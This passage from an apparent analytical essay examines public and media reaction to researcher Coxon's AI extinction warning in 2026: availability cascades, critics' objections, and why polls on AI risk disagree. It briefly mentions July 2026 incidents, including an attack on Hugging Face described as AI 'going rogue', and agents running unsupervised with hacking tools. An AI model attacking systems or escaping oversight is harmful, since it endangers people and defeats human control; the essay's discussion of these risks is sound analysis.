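The incidents of July 2026 came between the two, and OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their evaluations afterwards, according to Fortune (2026). Forlini thinks the attack on Hugging Face gave people a tangible example of AI going rogue. This fits Engagious's focus groups, in which an account of the same attack persuaded people who had not been persuaded by executives' warnings. It also helps explain why Sharma, who resigned five months before the incidents, reached so few people.

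Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger about data centres, which were not a political issue when Hinton left Google. Several polls showed opinion turning against them in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71% of Americans opposed having one nearby. People who already resent AI companies may be more willing to believe the worst about them. However, somebody who is angry about an electricity bill has no particular reason to expect extinction. The timing also fits only partly, because Sharma's resignation came just as opinion was turning and drew only a million views.

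None of these changes was nearly as large as the change in views. Lichtenberg therefore adds what he calls a less comfortable explanation, the "availability cascade" described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible when they keep coming across it, so they repeat it, and others come across it more often. In a related process, an information cascade, people see that many others have endorsed a claim and copy them instead of relying on their own judgement.

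When people who see a post bring in more viewers, a small difference in how readily they share it can greatly change the total audience. Suppose a million people see a post at first, and each viewer brings in 0.9 more on average. The total audience is 1 million ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10 million. If each viewer brings in 0.99 more instead, the total is 100 million. A slightly greater willingness to share, because of the incidents, the data centres or Hubinger's reply, could therefore multiply the audience by ten. Luck could too, for instance if a few large accounts picked up the post early.

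Kuran and Sunstein's theory applies to true claims as well as false ones, so the size of the audience is not evidence of whether Coxon was right, but it does matter who joined in. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously, but she presumably knew no more about the danger than they did. Hubinger and Marks had their own knowledge of the company, so their agreement added information.

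The Center for AI Safety wanted a milder version of the same process in 2023, when it published a list of names to make it easier for worried researchers to speak. Forlini hopes Coxon's post will do this for others inside the companies. Those researchers would be revealing worries they already had, whereas people in an information cascade may be adopting beliefs they would not have reached on their own.

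### The critics

Forlini's main criticism was that Coxon frightened people without giving them anything to do. A friend who covers the arts asked Forlini in a group chat what she thought of "the impending AI apocalypse" and what to do about it, and she found no answer in Coxon's post. Coxon urged other researchers in the laboratories to consider calling for different conditions, but he did not name a project to shut down, a law to pass or a leader who should resign.

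Coxon also gave no evidence of specific wrongdoing. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and predicted that this would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that he had revealed nothing that was not already public, so he was not really blowing the whistle on either company.

Coxon partly answered the first complaint in interviews. He told TIME that, at a minimum, leading companies should agree not to speed up recursive self-improvement, in which powerful internal models are used to build better ones. According to Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'*, he also thought American laboratories could coordinate their pace, and that in extreme circumstances they might need to temporarily stop improving models. But far more people saw the post than are likely to have read these interviews, and Lieu had already complained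 that warnings as vague as the post gave him too little to work with.

The interviews strengthen the second complaint. In the post, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. The next day he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. The two statements are consistent if he thinks taking part in the race is irresponsible. That is an argument about where the industry is heading, which leaked documents could not prove or disprove. A reader who expected a whistleblower would still have reason to feel misled.

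The science writer Philip Ball objected to the story itself in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He argued that the AI industry has imposed the idea of extinction on everyone else by presenting its own people as geniuses whose creations the rest of us can't understand. He was dismayed that so few journalists questioned whether building AI makes someone the right person to predict what it will do. This is a fair criticism of the coverage, because training a language model does not make anyone an expert on the future of humanity, and Coxon was a junior researcher.

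Ball's account of where the idea came from is less convincing. He himself mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, Stephen Hawking's warnings, and Yudkowsky and Soares. None of these people became known by selling AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the companies from building superintelligence.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport took the statements by Anthropic's staff as an admission of recklessness. He does not believe that systems built around language models can become superintelligent on their own. He thinks the real danger comes from a narrow kind of agent that runs for days without supervision, with hacking tools, few safety checks and a model without its usual guardrails. He argues that companies could stop developing these agents with almost no effect on their expected revenue.

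Newport guessed that Hubinger had such agents in mind, but Hubinger had written about superintelligence, which is a different and larger worry. Newport's conclusion should still interest campaigners, because he rejects the extinction argument and yet wants the companies to stop part of what they are doing. He also suggested that Congress might step in.

### Did opinion move?

The warnings frightened some people. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother, Molly Kinder, who read them on her phone after taking her children to school and stopped in the street. A pollster would have to ask the same question before and after 8 September to find out whether opinion changed among the public as a whole.

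In a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. Quinnipiac describes this as little changed since March, so the July incidents and Coxon's resignation, which both fell between the two polls, don't seem to have affected the answer much. But the question doesn't mention extinction, and somebody could fear a future superintelligence while finding today's chatbots useful.

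Other repeated questions show that opinion was already growing more negative before the resignation. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 30% of employed Americans in March 2026 were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% in April 2025 and 24% in May 2023. Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025.

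The longest series of polls on extinction comes from YouGov, which has asked since 2023 how concerned people are about the possibility of AI causing the end of the human race. It put the question to 20,810 Americans that April (YouGov, 2023) and repeated it in November. MarketingProfs reported the result for late 2024. YouGov found that concern had risen again by June 2025. In early 2026 it asked about "a technology" instead of AI, so that result is only roughly comparable.

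| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| Early 2026 ("a technology") | 41% |
| September 2026 | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

Concern fell by ten points between the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT was new and the pause letter was in the news, and the end of 2024. By June 2025, more than a year before Coxon's post, it had risen most of the way back.

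The September figures come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. Concern has since risen by 19 points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. Because the comparison spans three years, it can't separate the effect of the resignation from that of the July incidents or anything else.

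At least part of the political gap predates the resignation. In YouGov's early 2026 survey, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about a technology ending humanity. About ten days after Coxon's post, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). People often follow the leaders of their own party, so Trump's dismissal may well have discouraged Republicans from worrying, but these polls can't show whether it did.

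### Why the polls disagree

Much of the apparent reversal in opinion between the most striking poll figures from 2023 and 2026 comes from comparing different questions. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of US adults worried little or not at all about AI. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival.

Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", a wording that people who think the danger is remote can still agree with. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked about worry over AI more generally, counted people who worried only a little as unworried, and found that 28% of Americans were worried. YouGov asked about the end of the human race that same year and found that 46% were. The share of Americans reported as worried in 2023 therefore depended on the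 pollster and its method.

Pollsters also treat undecided people differently. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 13% expressed no opinion, compared with about 2% in Quinnipiac's. Leaving these people out raises the share concerned in the YouGov poll from 46% to about 53% and shrinks the gap with Quinnipiac from 27 points to about 21. The remaining gap comes from some mixture of wording, survey method and a real change in opinion, and nobody can say how much of it is real change.

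"Concerned" is ambiguous. Two people who both think extinction would be terrible but very unlikely may fall on opposite sides of the headline figure. One may say she is very concerned because of how bad it would be, and the other that he is not very concerned because of how unlikely it is.

Questions about likelihood avoid this problem, but polls ask them in different ways, so comparing their results can mislead. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 22% of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, while YouGov found that 44% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would end the human race. A campaigner could claim that belief had tripled by comparing the 22% with a September 2026 poll, reported in Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. A sceptic could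 claim that belief had collapsed by comparing YouGov's 44% with the 27% of voters who thought extinction likely in The Argument's mid-2026 poll.

Some changes in a poll's wording make little difference. YouGov's second 2023 poll asked first about the end of humanity from any cause and dropped an earlier question about AI becoming more intelligent than people. Critics had suspected that such details inflated the first poll's result, but about the same share of respondents were concerned in both polls.

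Headlines can also change the meaning of a poll result. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico poll about whether AI could destroy humanity. The earlier surveys showed that people can believe it could without being terrified.

Wilson found the contrast between the two Rethink Priorities figures striking. He argued that if 22% of people thought extinction at least moderately likely, then at least 22% ought to worry a lot. The figures are less contradictory than they look, because if 72% worried little or not at all, the other 28% worried at least a fair amount, and that group could include everyone in the 22%. But fewer than 10% worried a lot, so more than half of those who thought extinction at least moderately likely must have worried less than Wilson expected, perhaps because fifty years is a long time and most people have more immediate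 worries.

Polls on the pace of AI raise the same difficulty. In May 2026, 71% of Americans in an Economist/YouGov poll said AI was developing too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). An AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, a month after Coxon's post, put the figure at 64%, with only 8% saying too slowly. The two polls used different samples and probably offered different answers, so the lower figure doesn't show that the warnings reassured people.

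A reported fall in concern about loss of control, from 67% to 36%, is similarly suspect. The Seismic Foundation's own paper describes concern as steady near 60%. A real fall of 31 points would be three times the largest change in YouGov's series, but counting the answers differently could easily produce an apparent fall that large. In Quinnipiac's September poll, for example, 73% were at least somewhat concerned and 38% were very concerned, so comparing the first number with the second would show a fall of 35 points within a single survey. This explanation is a guess, but the paper's description is safer to use.

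Differences in how much respondents are thinking about AI widen these gaps. A question about human survival brings the subject to mind, and respondents in late September 2026 had just spent three weeks hearing about it. Few voters mentioned AI when The Argument's poll asked them to name the most important issues, which required them to think of it themselves, though that poll was taken before the July incidents.

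When Quinnipiac asked about AI in September, 91% of respondents thought it important for the United States to set guardrails. Given four options for what American companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Yet AI was still not among voters' top priorities in late October, seven weeks after Coxon's post.
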